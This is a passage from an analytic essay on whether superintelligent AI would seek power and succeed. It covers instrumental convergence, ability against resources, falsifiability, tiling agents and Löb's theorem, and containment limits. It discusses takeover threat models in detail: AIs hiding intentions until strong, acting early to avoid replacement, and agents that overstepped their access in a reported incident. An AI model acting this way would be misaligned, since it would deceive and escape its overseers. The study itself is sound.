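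The wording of the thesis raises a similar problem. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For example, extra money might improve the chance of delivering the milk compared with doing nothing, but not compared with going straight to the shop.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent with randomly chosen desires. He uses a number to represent how well each possible world would satisfy the agent. He assumes that we expect the same number for every world, that we think the actual number is as likely to be above that expectation by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that we learn nothing about the others from finding out the numbers for some worlds.

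In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring it enormous resources. If its desires also follow a normal distribution, then with three or more acts it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. In a realistic choice among $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

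A defender can object that a single choice is the wrong test, because resources are useful for what an agent does later. Gallow also studied sequences of choices, where he did find biases towards acts that leave more choices open and towards keeping one's present desires. But acts that leave more choices open also tend to leave more to chance, which makes an agent less likely to choose them. When a critic asked which effect would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow answered that he had no idea. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

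Gallow himself thinks critics should focus on how he assigns probabilities to desires. He assumes that how much an agent desires one world is unrelated to how much it desires another, which seems especially doubtful. An agent that loves a world with a trillion paperclips will probably also like one with a trillion and one. The assumption rules out this pattern, but the agents that worry Bostrom have exactly such goals.

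### When more power is the better choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from different assumptions and reaches a conclusion more favourable to the thesis. His agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. He assumes we know only that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the assignment equally likely, that utilities could fall in any range, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

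In Tarsney's simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other, plus others that it couldn't. He proves that an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and will choose it with probability 1 if it extends the agent's abilities in every direction. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

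Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent able to extend its abilities in every direction would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly about what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney's agent can seize power, do nothing with it, and end up with an outcome it could have had anyway. Gallow thinks a real agent may care how it got there. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might resent the time it spent taking over the world, even if it could then return to its calculations. If every path leads to a different outcome, gaining power never simply adds to the options an agent already had.

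Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank all positions by power in a way that predicts the choices of an agent with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome 1 and the others 0. Their expected utilities are:

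| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the power to avoid a disaster, and the other prefers the power to pursue a prize. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent they face can't predict which position it will choose.

The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because no position could be better for any goal. But whether the agent should risk trying for it still depends on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose its best outcome has a utility of 1, its worst has a utility of 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. If it expects 0.3 by leaving things alone, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if it already expects 0.95,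 it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney concludes that we would learn little from the thesis about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and trying to gain power is risky.

### From resources to people

The thesis gives most support to forecasts that an agent will seek resources and resist interference, and even these assume that doing so costs it little by its own standards. "The agent gains resources" is already a stronger claim, because it requires the agent to succeed, and its ability to do so is a separate question. Forecasts about what happens to people need further premises:

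| Outcome class | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent gains resources | Seeking them is worth the cost to it, and it succeeds |
| People lose control of their future | It seeks so much power that people can't keep enough to protect their interests |
| Humans die | Its plans kill people, and its goals don't give it enough reason to avoid this |
| Humans flourish | It values their welfare, or helping them remains the best way to get what it wants |

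Thorstad emphasises that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower everyone else permanently. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

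One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so obliging that any of them could get any topping by asking. They all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is likely if a superintelligence wants matter and energy that people are using.

Bostrom argues that we should expect harm because people might threaten an agent's plans and because their bodies are physical resources. Humans would die if the agent also doesn't care about them and removing them is worth the trouble, but the convergence thesis alone establishes neither condition. The investigator Ajeya Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The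 agents sought access and information that nobody had given them, as we would expect from the thesis. But the investigators traced this to the agents trying to pass tests, which doesn't tell us how agents would weigh human lives against a larger goal.

A warning needs less support than a forecast. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, though poor grounds for predicting that it will. Someone deciding whether to build such an agent may care about a much smaller chance than someone betting on what it will do.

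The forecast that humans will flourish needs at least as much support. A superintelligence might help people because it values their welfare, but only if its designers gave it that goal and not a measure that only correlates with it, like the score in the boat race. It might also help them because it needs their cooperation, but Bostrom warned that such help would last only as long as the need. An agent whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would stop cooperating once it expected to get more digits without humans, even though its goal had not changed.

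## Whether greater ability decides the outcome outside a game

Knowing what a superintelligence wants helps us predict the outcome only if it can get what it wants. Some writers almost take for granted that it can. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, compared people fighting such an AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. According to titotal, he saw no point in discussing how the fight would go, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

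Miles gave Liron Shapira a more cautious version in 2025, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He thought AI research would most likely speed up until very few people understood the latest systems, and he didn't know where things would go from there. But if those systems had a goal and could solve a very wide range of problems, including social ones, he thought they would probably achieve that goal.

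*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes its forecast without a "probably". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote its claim that "if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed". *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, supports the claim with the chess argument, using Stockfish as the stronger player. It also argues that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will get what it wants. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, but the forecast doesn't depend on a real AI following Sable's plan.

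### Helping and deciding

The blogger Nottingham put a modest version of the premise in symbols, in notes that a later post replaced. Suppose that agents A and B both want an event $E$ to happen, and that $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best plans they can find. If A is smarter and they have equal resources, then

$$P(E \mid \pi_A) \ge P(E \mid \pi_B).$$

This claim implies that greater ability raises the chance of success, but not by how much. It would hold if A had a 2% chance of success and B had 1%. It also describes two agents who want the same thing, so neither is trying to stop the other. Yudkowsky and Soares need the much stronger premise that the smarter agent's chance of success is close to 100% even though people oppose it and start with more resources.

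Nottingham mentions a common intuition that some available plan would make success certain. A reader pointed out that plans can keep improving forever without getting near certainty. For example, a series of plans might have success chances of 40%, 60%, 70% and 75%, each halving the distance to 80% but never reaching it. The agent with twenty options faced a similar limit, because there was a chance that nothing could work. Planning also uses resources, so an agent that puts more of them into finding a good plan has fewer left to carry it out.

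Miles argued that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, since large groups of people can do things that no individual could. He also thought that humans probably have close to the minimum intelligence needed to develop technology. Culture changes much faster than biology, so our ancestors would have developed technology soon after they became clever enough.

If Miles is right, a superintelligence could be far more capable than any one person. But he used large groups of people to show that such ability is possible, and in a conflict with humanity a superintelligence would face such a group. It would have to outdo organised humanity or stop people from organising.

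*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that an AI could take over while still failing at some tasks that people find easy, just as Stockfish beats everyone despite misjudging fortresses. This assumes that people couldn't steer the conflict towards the AI's weaknesses. Researchers did this to the Go program KataGo by training another program to beat it.

### When resources outweigh ability

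titotal objected that Miles's argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, Stockfish should obviously have beaten titotal even without its queen, but it lost nine games out of ten. titotal concluded that for any task, some disadvantage is too large for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have all the world's armed forces on their side while the AI still relied on them for electricity and computers. They might also have the help of another AI, less intelligent but easier to control.

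The conclusion that a large enough disadvantage outweighs greater ability is clearly right in extreme cases, since no amount of intelligence would help a program on a computer that was already unplugged. But it doesn't establish how large the disadvantage has to be, and titotal admitted that we can learn very little about this from the chess games. Generals have won battles with far fewer soldiers than their opponents. Secrets, new technology and betrayal also give the cleverer side opportunities that chess doesn't offer.

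Stockfish was also not built for odds games. One of titotal's readers compared it to an AI that needs a laboratory's unwitting help but gives up its plan because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is. Another pointed out that people regularly win strategy games in which the computer starts with far more resources. But those players can usually practise against the same opponent and start again after a defeat, while an AI might get only one attempt.

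It is also hard to say who has more resources. In a discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader calculated that humanity uses about 19.6 terawatts of power, 0.7% of what all living things use. Another replied that people still dominate other species, because they can change the world to suit themselves and other species can't stop them. The first reader attributed this to other species' poor coordination, arguing that the world's bacteria could overpower humanity if they acted together. By that reasoning, the combined armed forces titotal mentions are an advantage only if governments agree to combine them, and a clever opponent would try to prevent that.

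### A game with more options

Some of titotal's readers thought ability matters more in games with more options. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent. Chess rewards skill much more, but the best engines often draw with each other, so there may be little room to improve on their results. Real life has far more options than chess. One reader compared people to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules. Another expected even a small advantage in intelligence to be decisive.

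These readers assume that people miss many options that are much better than the ones they know, and that a superintelligence could find them. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives some reason to doubt that the best options would be completely unfamiliar. Superhuman chess programs rediscovered many of the openings people played. They control the centre and protect the king, as people do, but more effectively and consistently. Using these familiar strategies better was enough to beat every human player, so a superintelligence might not need secret tricks to win outside chess.

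Chess may still be a misleading guide, because both players know all the rules. If nature works in ways that people haven't discovered, whoever discovers them first gains options that the other side can't prepare for. Shapira described the view that people have already made the most useful discoveries. Miles replied that this argument would have seemed convincing in 1200, when many useful discoveries were still to come.

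Outside a game, people who are losing can also change the rules or undo their losses, which a chess player can't do. One of titotal's readers thought that human institutions would be easy to topple, citing Operation Bernhard, Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes in the Second World War. Another answered that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued a more secure note.

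This defence works only if people notice the attack and can repair the damage before the next one. That could be difficult against an AI that thinks much faster than they do. A third reader pointed out that real life, unlike chess, doesn't make opponents take turns, so such an AI could make a thousand moves for each move people made.

### Waiting until it is strong

titotal imagined people discovering a hostile AI while it was still weak. Several readers replied that a clever agent would avoid a fight it expected to lose. It would cooperate, make allies and gather resources in secret until it was strong enough to win. A chess player without a queen has to play on or resign, but an AI could simply not start the game.

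The reply depends on the agent knowing that it is weak, being able to hide its intentions and losing little by waiting. The Hugging Face agents attacked a company long before they could have won a conflict with people, and gained nothing useful from it. They were far from superintelligent, but even a very intelligent agent might have good reason to act early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today. If it waits, its chance will rise to 90%, but there is only a 5% chance that its developers won't replace it first. Waiting would give it a 4.5% chance overall, so it should act today.

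Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many stages between being powerless and being able to take over. They compare an AI in the middle stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily conquer the world. During these stages, people could notice problems and correct them, as they have with other technologies.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument by comparing AIs to captive dragons. They argue that however slowly the dragons grow up, they will turn on their captors together once they are all fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The underlying disagreement is about whether weak AIs would reveal what they would do if they were strong. Slow growth would give people time to correct them if they did, but would only make people more confident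 if they were good at hiding it.

### Weather and other hard-to-control systems

Another of titotal's readers argued that ability might make little difference in chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. A genius with excellent instruments could forecast tomorrow's weather much better than an ordinary person, but might do no better at forecasting the weather on a particular day a year from now.

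A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once its error reaches 100% of the normal variation in the weather. A forecast that starts with an error of 1% will have an error of 4% after four days, 16% after eight and 64% after twelve. If the starting error is a fraction $e$, the forecast stays useful for

$$T = 2\log_2(1/e) \text{ days}.$$

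| Starting error | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.001% | 33 |

Measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only twenty days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error of about one part in $10^{55}$. In the real atmosphere, extra precision probably helps even less than the formula implies, because very small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones.

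An agent doesn't always have to predict a system to get what it wants, though. A ship's captain can't forecast a storm a month ahead, but can change course when one appears and still reach port. The same reader suggested that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year in advance. An agent's success is doubtful when the result depends on a chaotic event and the agent can't correct course afterwards.

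The reader thought that a struggle for world domination might be like this, with intelligence giving an advantage only on average over a very long time. How much that matters depends on whether the agent can recover from a loss. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests. If it needs to win a majority of 101 contests, its chance of success is about 98%. But if a single loss would lead people to shut it down, its chance of surviving ten contests is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

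### Several agents with opposed aims

If several superintelligences want incompatible things, they can't all succeed. Suppose that one wants to use all the available energy to calculate digits of pi, and another wants to use it to make paperclips. Then

$$P(\text{pi agent succeeds}) + P(\text{paperclip agent succeeds}) \le 1,$$

however capable they are. If they are evenly matched, neither can have more than a 50% chance, and with ten evenly matched agents the limit is 10%. We can't be confident that an agent will succeed just because it is far more capable than people. It also has to be well ahead of its most capable rivals.

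Agents may be rivals even when their aims seem compatible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but they have a reason to fight over energy if each project might fail for lack of it.

AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests that several hostile AIs might keep one another in check and leave people unharmed, or they might join forces against people and agree on how to run the world. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

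A forecaster who can't say which AI will win might still be confident that one of them will, just as a spectator at a tournament may be sure that a professional will win without knowing which one. This forecast assumes that people are not serious contenders. It could be wrong if people were valuable allies to one of the AIs, or if the AIs were so evenly matched that none of them could win.

### What would prove the forecast wrong

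Critics also complain that the book offers no way to test its claims. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a chain of thought experiments instead. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, call a theory like the book's "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

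They argue that if the book were right about AIs' motives, people should already be seeing signs of it, yet millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They don't object that the book fails to predict exactly how an AI would win, and they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists.

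Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The coworker might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Most of this argument is about what AIs want, not whether they would get it. But S.K. argues in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that an AI's ability affects how much we can learn from its good behaviour. No known model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying.

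Suppose we put the chance that an AI is hostile at 50%, and assume that a harmless AI would never try to take over. If a hostile AI this weak would make a visible attempt only 2% of the time, then seeing no attempt lowers our estimate from 50% to 49.5%. If it would make one 80% of the time, the estimate falls to about 17%. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after this exchange, makes the 2% figure harder to defend because it showed that agents will sometimes start a conflict they can't win. But those agents weren't trying to take over, so the attack isn't a direct test of either view.

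*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reply to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable but denies that this makes them wrong. It says people's estimates depend largely on their starting assumptions and how much weight they give to theory. Some readers of the essay likewise argued that logic can show a future danger before anyone has seen an example. But logic only shows what follows from the premises, so we can't use it to determine how far ability outweighs resources in the real world.

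Yudkowsky's account of the Kasparov forecast from 2008 suggests what a test would look like. "Kasparov will win" is wrong if the game ends in any of the countless positions where he has lost or drawn. The equivalent here would be a world in which a superintelligence tried to do something and failed. For that failure to count, the forecaster has to specify four things in advance:

1. How to measure the AI's ability without looking at the result. Otherwise a defender could say that any AI that lost wasn't really superintelligent.
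2. What the AI wants. Otherwise a defender could say that whatever happened was what it wanted.
3. What resources each side has at the start.
4. A deadline, because an AI that has not succeeded yet might still succeed later.

Chess settles all four through ratings, rules, a starting position and a clock. The forecast "If a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed" specifies the aim, and survivors of such an attempt would know that the forecast was wrong, but nobody would be left to confirm it if it were right.

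This also makes it hard to bet on. In the discussion of the Mechanize essay, a reader who worried about catastrophe pointed out that money would be worthless to anyone who won a bet on it, so a sceptic would have to pay first and get more back later if the world survived. The reader and a sceptic discussed a payment of $1,000 in 2026 in return for $2,000, adjusted for changes in share prices, at the end of 2034. The sceptic thought the chance of human extinction this century was far below 1%, but guessed there was a 25% chance that the other person would fail to pay for ordinary reasons. The terms they would accept therefore depended more on trust than on their beliefs about AI.

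Researchers could learn more by testing weaker systems in games that are closer to real life. Some of titotal's readers suggested StarCraft, a strategy game in which players act at the same time and can't see everything their opponents do. Researchers could train AIs of different strengths to play with increasing handicaps and record the largest handicap each could overcome. The ability premise would become more plausible if stronger AIs kept overcoming larger handicaps, even in more complicated games, and less plausible if the handicaps soon stopped growing.

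No such test could include the combined resources of humanity, so even a long run of successes would leave some doubt. If people who expect a superintelligence to win dismissed failures because it would be different from any system tested so far, they couldn't use Stockfish's victories as evidence either.

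## What can be proved about an agent whose actions are unknown

A forecast based on a player's record can be very reliable, but it is never certain. In a few cases, however, people can prove the result without knowing the moves. One example is the board game Hex, which Piet Hein invented in 1942 and John Nash later reinvented.

Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. The stones never move. Alice tries to connect the top edge to the bottom edge with an unbroken chain of her stones, and Ben tries to connect the left edge to the right. Nash proved that whoever goes first can force a win. Suppose that Alice starts:

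1. Hex can't end in a draw. On a full board, only a chain of Ben's stones from left to right can stop Alice's stones from linking top and bottom, so exactly one of them has a winning chain.
2. One of the two must therefore be able to force a win. The game has to end, and it involves no luck or hidden information, so in principle someone could start from every possible full board and work backwards, marking each position as a win for Alice or for Ben.
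3. Suppose that Ben can force a win, using some strategy.
4. Alice could then steal his strategy. She places her first stone anywhere, ignores it, and plays as if Ben had started, flipping the board in her mind so that the strategy connects top to bottom.
5. If the strategy ever requires a stone where her ignored stone already stands, she plays somewhere else and ignores that stone instead. An extra stone of her own can never hurt her.
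6. Alice would then be certain to win, but so would Ben, which is impossible. Ben therefore has no such strategy, and by step 2 Alice can force a win.

Nash's proof doesn't show Alice which moves to make. On a two-by-two board, her strategy is easy to find. She takes a cell that touches all three others, which leaves her two ways to reach the far edge, and Ben can block only one. Researchers have used computers to find winning strategies for somewhat larger boards, but Nash's proof also covers a board with a million cells on each side.

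The proof shows that Alice could force a win, but if she is a beginner she may well lose. If we also assume that she plays perfectly, we can be certain that she will win without knowing where she will put any of her stones. Many players let whoever goes second swap sides after the opening move, and under that rule Ben can force a win by choosing the better side. The argument doesn't work for chess, where games can end in draws and having to move can ruin a good position.

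### Approving a successor

An agent that is deciding whether to build a more capable agent has a similar problem. Imagine a program that runs a city's water supply and could hand the job to a better program. By Vinge's principle, it can't list everything its successor will do. It has to approve the design using a statement about every action the successor might take:

$$\forall a\,(\text{the successor does } a \;\rightarrow\; \text{the goal is reached}).$$

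In words, for all actions $a$, if the successor does $a$, then the goal is reached. The symbol $\forall$, meaning "for all", is a quantifier that lets the builder make a claim about every action without naming any. Arbital turns this into a rule that the successor's actions, observations and internal states should appear only inside quantifiers. A successor that never did anything would also satisfy the formula, so the builder must separately show that it will act.

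People rely on something similar whenever they decide to think longer. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player that can't predict its own further thoughts but expects them to be aimed at winning. If it expected them to be aimed at losing, it would stop thinking and move.

In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent is unsuited to studying this kind of reasoning. The agent in that model chooses the action with the highest expected utility and can normally do any calculation instantly, so it could work out its successor's choices and would not need to reason about them in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs instead. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely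 on proofs, but considered this the best model available.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most obvious way of using proofs fails. Suppose that the builder and the successor use the same formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. Each acts only after finding a proof in $T$ that its action will lead to the goal. The builder would like to reason as follows:

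1. The successor will take an action only if there is a proof in $T$ that the action leads to the goal.
2. If there is a proof in $T$ that an action leads to the goal, then it really does.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will lead to the goal.

Step 2 looks harmless, since the builder already relies on $T$ for its own decisions. But the builder has to prove step 2 within $T$, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Let $\Box\varphi$ mean that there is a proof of the statement $\varphi$ in $T$, and let $T \vdash \varphi$ mean that we can prove $\varphi$ in $T$. Löb's theorem is then

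$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In words, if we can prove in $T$ that $\varphi$ is true if it has a proof in $T$, then we can prove $\varphi$ in $T$. Let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". If we could prove in $T$ that "0 = 1" is true if it has a proof in $T$, we could also prove that 0 = 1, and $T$ would be inconsistent. So if $T$ is consistent, we can't prove in $T$ that, in general, whatever $T$ proves is true.

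For the builder, $\varphi$ is a statement such as "this action leads to the goal". If the builder could prove step 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action, including poisoning the reservoir, leads to the goal.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct a statement $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if there is a proof of $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Assume that we have proved $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ in $T$. We can then reason within $T$:

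1. Suppose there is a proof of $\psi$. It gives us a proof of "if there is a proof of $\psi$, then $\varphi$", because the two are equivalent.
2. By checking the proof of $\psi$, we can also prove that there is one. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of $\varphi$.
3. So if there is a proof of $\psi$, there is a proof of $\varphi$, and by our assumption $\varphi$ is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if there is a proof of $\psi$, then $\varphi$. That is equivalent to $\psi$, so we have now proved $\psi$.
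5. Since there is a proof of $\psi$, step 3 gives us $\varphi$.

In the online discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic of MIRI suggested requiring a proof of safety for every proposed modification. The critic accepted that this would rule out some safe changes that nobody could prove safe, but didn't think the restriction mattered much. The reply was that MIRI's work had started from this strategy and had run into a different problem. If the successor will accept later modifications on the same terms, it will act on proofs that the builder has never seen, so the builder has to trust proofs in general.

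### Partial ways round it

The builder can approve the successor if the builder uses a stronger system than the successor. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with an extra axiom that everything provable in $T$ is true. A builder that uses $T_1$ can take step 2 for a successor that uses $T$, but that successor can't approve another agent that uses $T$. A builder that starts with five such layers of trust can have only five generations of descendants, each using a weaker system than the last, which is odd because the agents should be getting more capable.

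In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) similarly argues that, under idealised assumptions and for one theoretical kind of intelligence, an agent can't create a more intelligent agent without outside help. The idealisation matters a great deal, because Stockfish's programmers built a program that plays chess far better than they do.

A technique called parametric polymorphism avoids the weakening. The agents reason about an unspecified number $\kappa$, which can stand for the number of steps left. If the successor proves that the goal will hold for $\kappa$ steps, the builder may conclude only that it will hold for $\kappa - 1$. Because none of the agents assumes a particular value for $\kappa$, they can all use the same system.

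The technique suits goals that an agent can check one step at a time, such as keeping the water clean every day. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a stronger version that can also express goals such as getting something done eventually, where the deadline can be chosen later. Some goals remain hard to express, for reasons connected with the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It could press the button today, but it trusts tomorrow's agent to do it, so it waits. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and so does every agent after it, so nobody ever presses the button even though every agent was sure that somebody would.

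### From proofs to probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to fill this gap. They count an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when it has the chance.

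Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. They began with an agent that works out its response to every possible observation in one enormous calculation. If its environment rewards only what it does, and not how it thinks, the agent can never gain by modifying itself, because it could already choose to behave as the modified version would. The proof takes a few lines, but such an agent has already made all its later decisions, so it never has to trust its future self to make them.

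A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, so its decisions may not be the best combination. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability $p$, then pressing red is worth $5p$ on average and pressing green is worth $10(1 - p)$. It will press red whenever $p$ is above 2/3, even though it would do better by pressing green both times, so an agent like this would have good reason to rewrite itself.

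Demski and colleagues had to assume that such traps don't arise. Given this and several other assumptions, they proved that an agent of this kind never expects to do better by modifying itself. The agent doesn't need to know its future actions, only that they will follow its decision rule. This is the sort of general reasoning about a successor that Fallenstein and Soares wanted.

The other assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option, without knowing which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to "knowing how good your next move in chess will be" before you know the move, and admit that this assumption almost violates Vinge's principle. They present their results as mathematical sketches and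 have only conjectures about agents with limited time to calculate.

Someone can bet on Kasparov using only his past results, without knowing how good any of his moves are, but a newly designed successor agent has no past results.

### Questions that no procedure can always answer

Other theorems seem to rule out knowing what a capable program will do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can take any program, together with its input, and always answer correctly whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. His theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, and implies that no single procedure can correctly identify every program with that property. Questions about a program's text, or about a fixed number of steps, can be much easier:

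| Question | Is there one procedure that works for every program? |
|---|---|
| Is the program longer than 1,000 characters? | Yes, count them |
| Will it stop within a million steps? | Yes, run it for a million steps |
| Will it ever stop? | No |
| Will it ever print the number 7? | No |

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program $P$, we could write a new one that runs $P$ in isolation and then, if $P$ stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when $P$ stops, so the checker's answer would also show whether $P$ stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

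The argument shows that no checker can give the right answer for every program, but someone building a superintelligence only has to judge the one they intend to run. We know, despite Turing's theorem, that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will stop. A builder could also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. This checker would reject some safe programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one.

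We can prove things about a program even if nobody understands one of its components. Suppose a chess program gives such a component ten seconds to suggest a move. If the suggestion is on the list of legal moves, the program plays it. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the program plays the first move on the list. As long as the component can't tamper with the rest of the program, we can prove that the program will never make an illegal move, whatever is inside the component. This statement covers all possible actions, like the one the builder needs for its successor.

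Alfonseca and colleagues considered methods for proving that programs are correct, which engineers have used for tasks such as train scheduling. They argued that these methods work only for very restricted programs, while a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. But the component in the chess program can be just as general. The chess proof works because a short list determines whether a move is legal, and nobody has such a list of the actions that will never harm anyone.

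They also thought that a harm checker would have to simulate the program it was checking. Their own illustration, the busy beaver problem, gives a reason to doubt this. The problem is to find how much a very simple machine can write on a tape if it eventually stops. No general procedure can solve it. In 2016, people still believed, but couldn't prove, that about 40 machines with five states, or internal settings, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that covers every five-state machine. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

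A six-state machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps before it stops. No computer could run it one step at a time, but people proved that it stops by finding patterns that let them skip almost all the steps. So we can sometimes prove how a program will end without simulating it. Finding these patterns takes work, and a given program may not have any.

Real computers also have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is solvable for them. A machine with one kilobyte of memory and no outside input has about $10^{2466}$ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will never stop. Nobody could wait that long, so in practice the lack of time matters more than Turing's theorem.

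Only a warning about generality remains of the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. If a successor will run any program it is given, the builder can't prove much about its behaviour without restricting it. A proof that it will do no harm would also need true premises about the world and an exact definition of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assumed existed. They acknowledged that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and still feel confident that they are safe, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

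### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a more general reason for doubting that people can foresee what complex programs will do. *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity* explains computational irreducibility, his idea that some systems that follow fixed rules have no closed-form solution or other shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to simulate every step. Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed the idea in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024).

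Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. Each cell turns black if exactly one of these conditions holds, and otherwise turns white:

- Its left neighbour is black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour is black.

When the pattern starts from a single black cell, the colours in the middle seem random. Wolfram suspects that nobody can find the middle cell's colour after $n$ steps much faster than by running all $n$ steps.

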